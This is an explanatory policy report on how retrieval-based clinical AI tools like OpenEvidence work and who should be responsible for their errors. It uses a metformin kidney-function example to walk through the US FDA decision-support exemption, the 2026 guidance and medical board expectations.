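# Regulating retrieval-based clinical AI: the responsibilities of clinicians, researchers, developers and regulators

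## How retrieval-based clinical tools work and who controls each part

Retrieval-based clinical tools are software that answers questions about patient care by searching medical documents and having a language model write a reply that cites what the search found. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large quantities of it. The documents a tool may search are its corpus, which can include journal articles, clinical guidelines, drug labels, a hospital's protocols and a patient's own record. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and its answers draw on both the retrieved documents and what the model learned in training.

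Several parties contribute to each answer. A publisher issues the documents. A developer selects them and builds the search, and a model supplier trains the language model. A hospital may connect the product to its patient records. A clinician asks the question and acts on the reply, and a regulator decides which of these activities need official review. Responsibility for a bad answer depends largely on who could have prevented it, so how the tools work matters to the policy debate.

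The most widely studied product is OpenEvidence, a free service for verified US clinicians. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of its use in JAMA on October 15, 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. In total, 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *When the answer will be there* (2026). A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and less than a seventh were about diagnosis. In every specialty, at least 35% of physicians' questions were about subjects outside that specialty, and in emergency medicine 88% were.

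The study measured use and did not assess whether the answers were right. The medical blog iamedicale pointed out in *OpenEvidence* (2026) that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the company.

Other figures come from the company. It counted 30 million questions and consultations in one month, according to a June 2026 New York Times story that the Miami Herald ran as *Have a thorny medical question?*. The same story reported that more than half of US physicians were regular users, and by October *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reported two-thirds. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career service for doctors, had found 45%. Rivals include UpToDate, an older electronic reference that now has a chatbot interface, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, and ClinicalKey AI from the publisher Elsevier.

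### One question, two answers

Suppose a clinician asks one of these tools whether metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, is contraindicated for a 60-year-old Black man whose blood creatinine is 2.5 mg/dL. "Contraindicated" means that the patient should not take the drug. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, and when they work poorly it can accumulate and contribute to lactic acidosis, a sometimes fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Healthy kidneys also remove creatinine, a waste product, so a high level suggests poor kidney function.

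The US metformin label sets its limits by estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) rather than creatinine. The eGFR is an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. According to Cardinal Health's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2025), one current version of the label, metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, and starting it between 30 and 45 "is not recommended". If the eGFR of a patient already taking metformin falls below 45, the prescriber should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. If it falls below 30, the patient should stop taking the drug.

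Somebody therefore has to convert creatinine into eGFR, and the label's section on kidney impairment names no equation for doing so. Two candidates come from the same research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), a US government research institute, publishes both. The 2009 equation appears in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*:

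eGFR = 141 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if African American]

Here SCr is the creatinine level in mg/dL, and κ and α are constants that differ by sex. For men κ is 0.9. This patient's ratio, 2.5/0.9, is about 2.778. Because that is greater than 1, the "min" term equals 1 and drops out, which leaves:

141 × 2.778^−1.209 × 0.993^60 × 1.159 = 141 × 0.2908 × 0.6561 × 1.159 ≈ 31.2

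The 2021 equation, in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, has the same form with slightly different constants and no term for race:

142 × 2.778^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 = 142 × 0.2935 × 0.6886 ≈ 28.7

The answer to the clinician's question is no by the 2009 equation and yes by the 2021 equation. How much this matters depends on whether the man already takes metformin, which the question doesn't state. If he has never taken it, starting it is against the label's advice at either value. If he takes it now, the clinician should decide whether to continue it at an eGFR of 31.2, but should stop it at 28.7.

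Current US practice favors the 2021 equation. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories adopt it immediately. NIDDK supports the move and keeps the older equation "for reference purposes only". However, the review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the separate value for Black patients, which gives 26.9 for the same man. A commentary in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, *The new GFR equations* (2023), notes that Black patients now get lower estimates than before and raises the question of whether the change will have unintended consequences.

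Roughly 85 to 90% of creatinine-based estimates fall within 30% of the measured filtration rate, whichever of these equations a laboratory uses, so a gap of 2.5 units is small compared with the error in either result. NIDDK adds that the 2021 equation underestimates the rate in Black people by about 4% on average. Correcting for that would raise 28.7 to about 29.9, which is practically at the cut-off. For cases close to a dosing threshold, NIDDK advises a combined equation that also uses cystatin C, another substance measured in the blood. Arguably, the best reply to the clinician would give the current estimate, point out that the patient is on the borderline, and suggest the additional test, rather than just answer yes or no.

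### From the documents to the reply

A language model without retrieval answers from its training alone. The 2009 equation was the most common one in the United States when its replacement appeared, so a good deal of the medical text a model learns from presumably relies on it. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which language models used outdated race-based equations to estimate kidney function. A model's training also stops at some date, and an answer drawn from it comes with no document for the reader to open.

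Retrieval lets the developer update the corpus without retraining the model. Rhett Alden, chief technology officer of Elsevier's health business, told TechTarget in *Investigating how GenAI can support clinical decision-making* that clinicians tend to assume Elsevier trained a language model on its own books and journals. ClinicalKey AI instead searches those books and journals for each question and has a model summarize the paragraphs it finds.

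Before anyone asks a question, the developer's software indexes the documents that the tool will search. It splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software then stores the vectors in a database. ClinicalKey AI's documents come from Elsevier's publications and outside sources such as the American College of Cardiology and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and clinicians working for Elsevier review the content regularly.

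In the metformin case, indexing can fail because the 2021 equation is missing from the corpus or because the 2009 equation is there with nothing to mark it as old. The second problem can arise even when the publisher has labeled the equation as old. NIDDK puts the warning "for reference purposes only" at the top of its page on the older equations, several paragraphs before the 2009 formula, so software that cuts the page into passages may well separate the two. Page titles can also mislead. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives the race-free formula, but another version of the foundation's page, under the same title, describes an equation that "Estimates GFR from serum creatinine, age, sex, and race." A passage from that version would present the 2009 method under a 2021 title. Publishers control a document's wording, its dates and any withdrawal. The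 developer controls which documents enter the corpus, how the software cuts them and whether each passage keeps its date and warnings.

When the clinician submits a question, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Yang and colleagues call this dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval matches words more directly, and hybrid systems combine the two. All of these methods select passages that resemble the question, which are not always the ones the clinician needs. A question about a Black man resembles a passage with a term for African American patients more than it resembles a formula that leaves race out. The search could therefore favor the superseded equation because the clinician described the patient fully. It could also return the metformin label and no equation, since the question never mentions one.

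The developer designs the search, but the clinician partly controls it through the wording of the question. Alden told TechTarget that if a neurological drug may interact with hormonal birth control, a question that specifies a female patient is more likely to bring up the interaction than a general question about precautions. In the metformin case, the wording can reverse the result. If the clinician leaves out the man's race, the 2009 equation gives 26.9 instead of 31.2, and an outdated document then leads to the same conclusion as the current one.

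A search usually finds more passages than the model can use well, so many systems add a ranking step that reorders the results and passes on only the best. The developer chooses the ranking criteria, which might include closeness to the question, date, the standing of the source or the strength of the research. OpenEvidence has moved toward making the strength of the research visible. Its EvidenceGrade feature rates the quality of medical literature using GRADE, a standard framework for judging evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A high rating does not mean that a study is current, because a sound study can support a method that the profession has since replaced.

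Official sources can also be partly out of date. In its safety announcement on metformin, FDA (2016) moved the drug's limits from creatinine to eGFR and set the cut-off at 30. That cut-off is still in force, but the announcement says that eGFR takes account of the patient's "age, sex, race and/or weight", which no longer describes the equation in general US use. A ranking that favors official sources and close matches to the question would probably place the announcement near the top. Developers can also differ over which authority to follow. Heidi's *Primary Safety Concern*, a published answer on metformin from another vendor of clinical AI, takes its dosing thresholds from the 2022 guideline of KDIGO, an international kidney-disease organization.

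In the last automated step, generation, the model receives the question with the top passages and writes the reply. The answer may be wrong even when the model has the right documents. The model might blur the label's "not recommended" into "contraindicated", or get the arithmetic wrong. It might cite the drug label for the figure of 31.2, which appears nowhere in the label. That last error is a failure of citation support, meaning that the cited source does not contain what the answer attributes to it. If the search returned no equation, the model may supply one from training, and the reply will look as well sourced as any other. Yang and colleagues concede that only human inspection can reliably establish which part of a response came from which passage. They also warn of conflicts between retrieved documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training, as in the metformin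 case.

The model supplier and the developer both control generation. The supplier trains the model, and the developer chooses it and writes its standing instructions, which could, for example, require the model to report any conflict among its sources. One company can hold both roles. OpenEvidence released three models of its own in September 2026, and one, Darwin, achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). This is a strong result on medical knowledge, but exam questions have one agreed answer and don't come with conflicting documents, so the score is weak evidence of how the product would handle the two kidney equations.

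The clinician then reads the reply and may or may not open the sources. In the metformin case, a careful reader who opened them could be wrongly reassured, because the 2009 equation is genuine, a government institute publishes it, and the citation would lead to a page that contains it. *OpenEvidence* reports that, according to the editorial accompanying the JAMA study, a reference does not guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

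### Who can change what

The table sets out the same process by party, with the limits of each party's reach.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do in the metformin case | What lies beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Content, dates, corrections and licenses | Repeat the warning beside the 2009 formula itself | How a tool cuts and ranks its pages |
| Developer | Corpus, search, ranking, instructions to the model, display of sources | Drop or label the 2009 passage; make the tool flag conflicts | Facts about the patient that nobody has entered |
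| Model supplier | Training and general behavior of the model | Train the model to report disagreement among passages | Which passages the model receives |
| Hospital | Official access, links to records, local protocols, staff training | Add a protocol that names its laboratory's equation | Use on private phones; the product's inner workings |
| Clinician | Wording of the question, checking, the decision | State whether the man already takes metformin; order a cystatin C test | Documents that the search never returned |
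| Regulator | Drug labels; which products need review | Name an equation in the label; require tests with conflicting sources | Individual answers |

The hospital's row has changed the most in the past year. OpenEvidence spread first among individual doctors, often without their employers' knowledge. According to the Miami Herald, about a third of the 9,000 doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, were regular users by the time its executives learned of it in 2025. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced a link to the tool from its patient records, but it withheld the patient data from the tool pending "rigorous testing and controls".

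OpenEvidence announced on December 3, 2026 that any US hospital could connect its tool to the hospital's record system for free, according to Hughes (2026) in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The connected version can combine published evidence with details from the patient's record and the hospital's own protocols, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. The company says it partners with more than 500 health systems and provider groups. It reports that over 60% of queries at one of them, Cedars-Sinai, drew on the patient's record six months after launch.

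Linking the tool to the patient's record gives the hospital more influence over the answer, but it also adds a way for the answer to go wrong. The record may contain eGFR results from before and after the laboratory changed equations. An older result of 31 followed by a newer one of 29 would look like a slow decline, even if the man's kidneys had not changed. For this reason, NIDDK cautions that trends should come from a single equation. The hospital can know when its laboratory made the switch, but the developer of a general product cannot.

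The FDA regulates medical products and is also a source of what the tools cite. It approves the drug labels, and in 2016 it required manufacturers to adopt the cut-off of 30 that decides the metformin question. It has less authority over the tools themselves, because US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device.

One company may fill more than one of the roles in the table. Elsevier is both publisher and developer. OpenEvidence is now a developer and a model supplier, and it licenses material from publishers such as the JAMA Network. A hospital that loads its protocols into a tool acts as a publisher for its own staff. Combining roles can make accountability simpler, as when Elsevier both corrects a textbook and updates its index. It can also remove an outside check, because when one company supplies both the model and the product,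 there is no separate developer with a reason to test the model independently.

### Three views of the main safeguard

Yang and colleagues wrote when such tools were much less common, and they were hopeful. They argued that retrieval could make answers more reliable by grounding them in traceable sources, and could promote equity by bringing in evidence on groups that a model's training data neglect. Their perspective article contains no new data, and they described most of these benefits as possibilities. They also listed serious limits, including biased sources and the leakage of private information from retrieval databases. They recommended "a multidisciplinary collaboration among clinicians, researchers, stakeholders, and regulators" to address compatibility with record systems, clinicians' trust and staff training.

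Collaboration does not assign duties, though few people would object to it and the metformin case supports it insofar as no single party controls every step. When an answer rests on an outdated equation, each party can point to another that might have caught the error. There are broadly three positions on who should carry the main burden, which is the disagreement that matters for regulation.

On one view, the clinician is the main safeguard, because the tool shows its sources and a trained professional who knows the patient examines them and makes the decision. On another, the main burden belongs to the developer, who selects the corpus and designs the search, and so should have to show that the product is safe before clinicians rely on it. A third view places the main responsibility on the hospital, which can test a tool on its own patients, set the terms of its use and watch for errors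 that both a distant developer and a busy doctor would miss. People can combine these views. The preprint *From Hallucinations to Help*, for example, says that clinicians must keep final authority and also calls on policymakers for standardized audits of bias. The views still differ over who must act first and who is responsible for the harm if the man in the example keeps taking a drug that he should have stopped.

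## The view that clinicians should be the safeguard, and the US exemption built on it

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided its maker intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for its advice. Software that qualifies can reach clinicians without any official review. The exemption makes sense only if a trained professional who can see the sources is a good enough safeguard.

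### The case for relying on clinicians

In the metformin example, only the clinician can ask the man whether he already takes the drug, order a cystatin C test, or set aside an answer that doesn't fit him, because developers and regulators never meet him.

Doctors have long used textbooks that may contain outdated equations, and the usual protection is a trained reader, not a government review. On this view, a tool that finds and summarizes the same literature is a faster reference and deserves the same treatment. There is also a legal argument for the exemption. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), FDA arguably never had authority over some of the software that Congress exempted, either because it was not a device or because the First Amendment's protection of speech limits the regulation of software.

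Review before sale also has drawbacks, and Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, makes the fullest case for this. Scott Gottlieb, who led FDA from 2017 to 2019, writes that many makers of electronic record systems deliberately left analytical features out of their software to avoid costly and uncertain regulation. Developers often sold such features as separate medical devices, but he doubts that this would work well for AI that needs to draw on the whole patient record. He would exempt tools from premarket review if they add to what clinicians know and leave diagnosis and treatment to them. Developers would still have to meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and FDA would later use evidence from real use to verify that the tools improve decisions. Gottlieb is a partner at a venture capital firm and sits on the board of Tempus AI, a health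 technology company, according to Healthcare Dive, so he has interests in the matter.

In one study that Gottlieb cites, ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, yet giving physicians the chatbot did not significantly improve their decisions. Gottlieb attributes this partly to the chatbot being a separate portal outside the patient record. But the result also suggests that human judgment can filter out good advice as well as bad.

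Hospitals have also complained about delay. In comments on an earlier FDA draft, the American Hospital Association feared that many existing algorithms would need FDA approval and that new ones would come more slowly. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* go further and warn that FDA's caution could block tools capable of reducing clinician burnout by 30% and diagnostic errors by 20%. Those figures come from pilot studies, which are a weak basis for a national estimate.

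The argument about delay is especially strong for retrieval-based tools. When the kidney societies told US laboratories to switch equations at once, a developer could have replaced the old document within days. If a regulator had needed to approve the change first, clinicians would have kept receiving the old answer until it did. However, the delay would be far shorter if the regulator approved the developer's method of updating the corpus rather than each update.

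The view as a whole can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. The tool shows the clinician the basis for its answer.
2. The clinician has the time and training to judge that basis.
3. The clinician does judge it before acting.
4. Therefore, the clinician will stop most bad answers before they harm a patient.

The law mainly addresses whether the tool shows the basis for its output. It addresses time and training to some extent, but does very little to address whether clinicians look at that basis.

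### What Congress exempted

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 13, 2016. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list five kinds of software that the Act removed from the definition of a device: software for running a health facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, for storing or displaying data, and for some clinical decision support. Decision-support software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

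- **Criterion 1 (inputs it may not use).** The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
- **Criterion 2 (inputs it may use).** Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about a patient or more general, such as published studies and guidelines.
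- **Criterion 3 (user and role).** Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- **Criterion 4 (independent review).** Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

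"Health professional" covers physicians, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and others with a license, registration or certificate. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to end the exemption for a software function by issuing an order, after notice and public comment, finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

All four criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. How people actually use it is a separate matter.

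### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA has issued guidance on how it currently interprets the criteria, but the guidance does not bind developers. After drafts in 2017 and 2019, the agency issued a final version in September 2022 that many in the industry considered stricter than the statute. On January 6, 2026, it replaced that version with the current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions.

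Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the 2022 and 2026 versions criterion by criterion. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the patient | The kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance to care |
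| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails Criterion 3, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| A risk score for a disease | Makes the software a device | FDA will not enforce the rules in several examples |
| Urgent decisions | Fail Criterion 3 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Explanation of the basis | Detailed disclosure | Mostly the same topics, but in less detail and without overloading the reader |

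FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment, and they wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Lawyers at the firm Covington, however, see no fundamental shift toward deregulation and point out that many of the old policies remain (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

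They also observe that FDA does not directly address chatbots for clinicians. The guidance mentions AI only in a list of techniques that a product's labeling might describe. Anyone who applies it to a retrieval-based tool is therefore extending rules that FDA wrote with simpler software in mind.

### What the guidance asks of the sources

The guidance on Criterion 2 bears directly on the corpus. In it, FDA takes "other medical information" to mean peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and similar material. Such material must rest on evidence, leave out nothing material, and have passed an independent check of its accuracy and reliability. Its examples also include textbooks, approved drug labels and government agency recommendations.

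The other phrase is "well-understood and accepted sources". FDA defines these as sources that reflect knowledge and practices widely accepted in medicine or science and supported by scientific evidence. It applies the phrase to the relevance of patient information and uses it again in its examples. One example is a tool that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis. FDA will not enforce the device rules against this tool unless the diagnosis is based on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. Covington adds that FDA has not explained how to treat emerging evidence or proprietary algorithms.

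These tests mostly concern the type of source. The 2009 kidney equation does well on this because it comes from peer-reviewed research and a government institute publishes it. Whether it is still widely accepted is debatable, because US and European recommendations differ.

The requirement not to omit material information is more demanding. A passage with the 2009 formula but without NIDDK's warning would fail it. A developer who took the requirement seriously would have to check the passages as well as the documents, although the guidance never mentions passages. In a footnote to an example about drug recommendations, FDA also says that developers should keep information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to get the current version, such as a link to DailyMed, an online source of drug labels. But FDA explains that "should" in its guidance marks a recommendation,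 not a requirement.

Criterion 2 is about what goes into the software. It does not cover mistakes that a language model makes when it writes from good sources. The protection against such errors has to come from Criterion 4, for which FDA recommends that the developer disclose:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs about the patient, how to obtain this, and what quality it must have;
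- in plain language, how the developer built and validated it, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether these apply to their own patients;
- with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing data.

The clinician should also be able to identify the sources themselves, such as a guideline with its date or version.

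Two tools that rank treatments for a patient by analyzing a database of clinical studies show how much the exemption can depend on disclosure. The cancer drug tool is exempt. It explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study, shows which ones best match the patient and adds the warnings from current drug labels. The depression tool does not make the full reports available or show which studies best match the patient, and FDA counts it as a device. FDA does not say whether a link to an article that the clinician would have to buy makes the full report "available", which could matter for tools that cite paywalled journals.

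Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets to protect. An exempt product doesn't go through FDA review, so its developer is the first and often the only judge of whether it has disclosed enough.

### Single recommendations, urgent decisions and patients

FDA considers software that gives one specific answer to be a device, because "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" goes beyond supporting the professional and so fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the requirements that legally apply. This can cover, for example, a tool that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.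 If the tool also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA will regulate it.

The change addresses a reasonable complaint that, under the 2022 guidance, developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one made medical sense. However, Covington notes that FDA has not told developers how to establish that a single option is clinically appropriate.

Another law firm, Cooley, describes such software as "non-device" in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). FDA did not write that, and the difference matters because an exemption comes from Congress, while FDA can end its discretion whenever it wishes. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the outcome for developers is the same for now, but that FDA has kept the flexibility to change its mind.

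FDA treats urgent decisions more strictly because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also believes that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Cooley objects that FDA supports this with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer research on how clinicians use AI advice is a better test of the belief.

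FDA has never defined "time-critical", so developers must infer its limits from examples. FDA will not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from a few routine facts, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts risk over the next 24 hours. Decisions about hospital patients are not always urgent, so a tool that analyzes a patient's daily blood panel and suggests intravenous fluids, partly to prevent acidosis, can be exempt. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician Sumant Ranji expects that even tools giving fairly specific advice for acutely ill patients may no longer count as devices. This fits the fluids example, but alerts for stroke and sepsis remain devices. Ranji also warns that wider use could increase automation bias and leave new clinicians less skilled.

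Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, because Criterion 3 requires a professional user. Under other policies, the FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules for some of these products. Covington notes that earlier drafts proposed this approach for certain patient-facing tools, but neither the 2022 nor the 2026 guidance includes it.

### The metformin question under the four criteria

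The FDA applies the criteria to a software function with a declared purpose, not to individual answers. So suppose a developer offers a software function that helps clinicians check drugs against a patient's kidney function when there is no hurry, and the clinician enters the man's age and his creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL.

A tool that reads a single laboratory result meets criterion 1, because FDA regards such a result as medical information. Software that derived the creatinine value from the chemical reaction in the test would fail. The answer is less clear for a tool that reads a series of results from the patient's record. FDA classes repeated measurements of troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours as a "pattern", which fails the criterion, but it allows daily blood panels. Occasional creatinine results over several years would probably also be allowed.

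The drug label and the kidney institute's pages satisfy Criterion 2, unless a passage has lost the warning that makes it accurate.

Criterion 3 is harder. FDA's list of exempt functions includes alerts about diseases that rule out a drug, such as a notice that a patient with asthma should not get a certain kind of beta-blocker. A notice about metformin and poor kidney function looks very similar. But "stop metformin" also looks like a specific treatment directive, which fails the criterion, and the guidance does not explain how to tell the two apart. If the reply is a directive, the developer needs enforcement discretion, which applies only if a single option is clinically appropriate. An eGFR of 28.7 is so close to the cut-off that ordering a cystatin C test first is also sensible. The developer's legal position is therefore weakest when the tool gives a blunt answer to a borderline case,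 which seems a good result whether or not FDA planned it.

To meet Criterion 4, the tool should name the equation and its year, show the values it used, link to the current label and point out that it is unclear from the question whether the man already takes the drug. A reply that gave an eGFR of 31.2 and cited only the label would not let the clinician see where the number came from. If the product regularly answered like this, it would be hard to argue that it was intended to enable independent review.

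A careful version of the tool would thus be exempt, but it could still give the wrong answer. If it openly used the 2009 equation, with a date and a working link, its developer could make a reasonable case that it meets Criterion 4, even though it could still show the clinician a result above the cut-off for this man.

Changing one fact at a time changes the legal status:

- **The decision is urgent.** The developer now offers the function for decisions that emergency doctors must make within minutes. It fails Criterion 4 however well it shows its sources, so it is a device. Enforcement discretion for single recommendations does not help, because the software would have to meet the other criteria.
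- **The patient is the user.** The man asks the question himself, in a version for the public. The function fails Criterion 3 and is a device, even if the reply is the same word for word.
- **An image is an input.** The tool also analyzes an ultrasound scan of the man's kidneys. It fails Criterion 1 and is a device. If it reads the radiologist's written report of the scan instead, it can be exempt again.

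In each case, the regulatory status depends on what the developer offers and to whom. This works well for a product with one use, but a general question-answering tool has thousands. Even if its developer declares that it is not for urgent decisions, an emergency doctor can still ask it about one.

### What the profession expects of physicians

Since the exemption relies on a professional's judgment, the professional's duties are part of the safeguard. US state medical boards license and discipline physicians. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents these boards, and its delegates adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. The policy is not binding, but the legal publisher JD Supra considers it significant because the federation's members have authority to regulate physicians who use AI.

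FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm that occurs. A physician who follows AI advice should be able to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the advice should document why. Failing to apply human judgment to an AI output violates the physician's professional duties. Payne (2024) writes in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that responsibility stays with doctors even when a hospital or other employer supplies the tool.

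For the metformin patient, the physician could not adequately justify continuing the drug by saying only that the tool gave an eGFR of 31. The physician would have to explain why that estimate was the right one to use. A physician who ignored the tool's answer would still have this duty, because the federation expects the record to show how the physician used the result.

The federation also expects physicians to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs so that they can assess its reliability and detect bias. Few doctors could do this for a commercial language model. FDA has moved toward less detailed disclosure by developers, so the medical boards expect physicians to know things that FDA does not require developers of exempt tools to tell them. For algorithms too complex for anyone to follow, the federation asks physicians only for a reasonable interpretation of how the tool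 reached its output and an explanation of why following or ignoring it met the standard of care.

Even the federation assigns some responsibility to others besides the physician. It says that hospitals and others who select AI tools should train physicians, give them performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. It wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit when they investigate a physician who relied on one.

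Other professional bodies agree that physicians must keep control of decisions, but that does not mean they want physicians to bear all the responsibility. The American College of Physicians says in a position paper, summarized in ACP (2024), that AI should complement clinicians' decision making, not replace it. The American Medical Association calls for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk (AMA). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told FDA that developers should answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The view that clinicians alone should be the safeguard is therefore easier to find among those who want lighter regulation than among the clinicians who would bear the responsibility.

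### Being able to check and actually checking

The exemption's main weakness is the step from premise 1 to premise 3. A developer must intend its software to enable review, and it can follow FDA's recommendations by publishing the right descriptions and showing the sources. But nobody has to measure how often clinicians open those sources, or whether they would notice a superseded equation if they did. FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. A tool that made checking easy could still be exempt even if research found that hardly any clinicians checked.

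The premise about time and training is also doubtful for general tools. In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes a user with "sufficient time and training" to understand the sources. But the JAMA study found that physicians often ask OpenEvidence about subjects outside their specialty. A dermatologist can understand the metformin label without knowing that the equation for estimating kidney function has changed. Even for an expert, checking the sources that a tool displays will not reveal the ones its search missed.

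Gottlieb makes the strongest argument for relying on clinicians, and his proposal includes two protections that the exemption lacks: FDA criteria for design and validation before release, and evidence from real use afterward. Congress gave FDA no such program for software outside the definition of a device.

Defenders can reply that FDA can respond if things go wrong. It tightened its reading of the criteria in 2022 and loosened it in 2026 without a comment period, so it could presumably tighten it again just as fast. It can also withdraw enforcement discretion, and the Secretary can end the exemption for a dangerous function. These are real powers, but FDA cannot interpret the statute more narrowly than its words allow, and critics thought it had already done so in 2022. The Secretary needs grounds for expecting serious harm before issuing an order, and it is unclear who would gather the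 evidence about products that FDA does not monitor. FDA is now reconsidering some of its rules in this area. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes some overlap with the decision-support rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to keep to the existing boundary and not apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition.

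The other reply is that physicians still face professional discipline and malpractice law. A physician who could lose a license has a strong reason to check the AI's output, and must document their reasons, which leaves a record that others can examine. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) also says that a new group will draft recommendations or model guidelines for medical boards on AI decision support, especially tools that work with little or no supervision by a physician.

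However, medical boards generally discipline physicians after the event and one at a time. The federation itself says that boards regulate licensees, not tools. If many physicians relied on the same outdated passage, a board could investigate each of them but could not make the developer correct the corpus.

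## The view that developers should prove safety, and the FDA's 2026 proposals

People who want developers to have the main responsibility point out that only the developer can remove an outdated equation from a tool for everyone who uses it. They think the developer should have to prove that the product is safe, and keep proving it as the product changes.

In August 2026, the FDA asked the public how a duty to prove safety might work for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. Its discussion paper describes in the most detail so far what a US developer might have to prove. The paper is not binding, and many of the tools that clinicians now use may fall outside its scope.

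### What the developer can see and fix

The best argument for this view is scale. OpenEvidence receives 30 million questions and consultations a month, or about 43 per user. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a particular dangerous error. An average user would see it about once in 20 years and have no reason to suspect a pattern, but the company would send out about 3,000 such answers every month. If it keeps records of them, it can look for a common cause, correct the corpus or the search, and ask the same questions again to check that the fix worked.

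The developer can also run tests that no clinician would have time for. In the metformin case, it could put both kidney equations in the corpus, ask the question with and without the patient's race, and see which equation the tool uses. A clinician normally asks once, in one wording. If 700,000 clinicians each have to find the outdated passage, most of that effort is duplicated and some of them will miss it.

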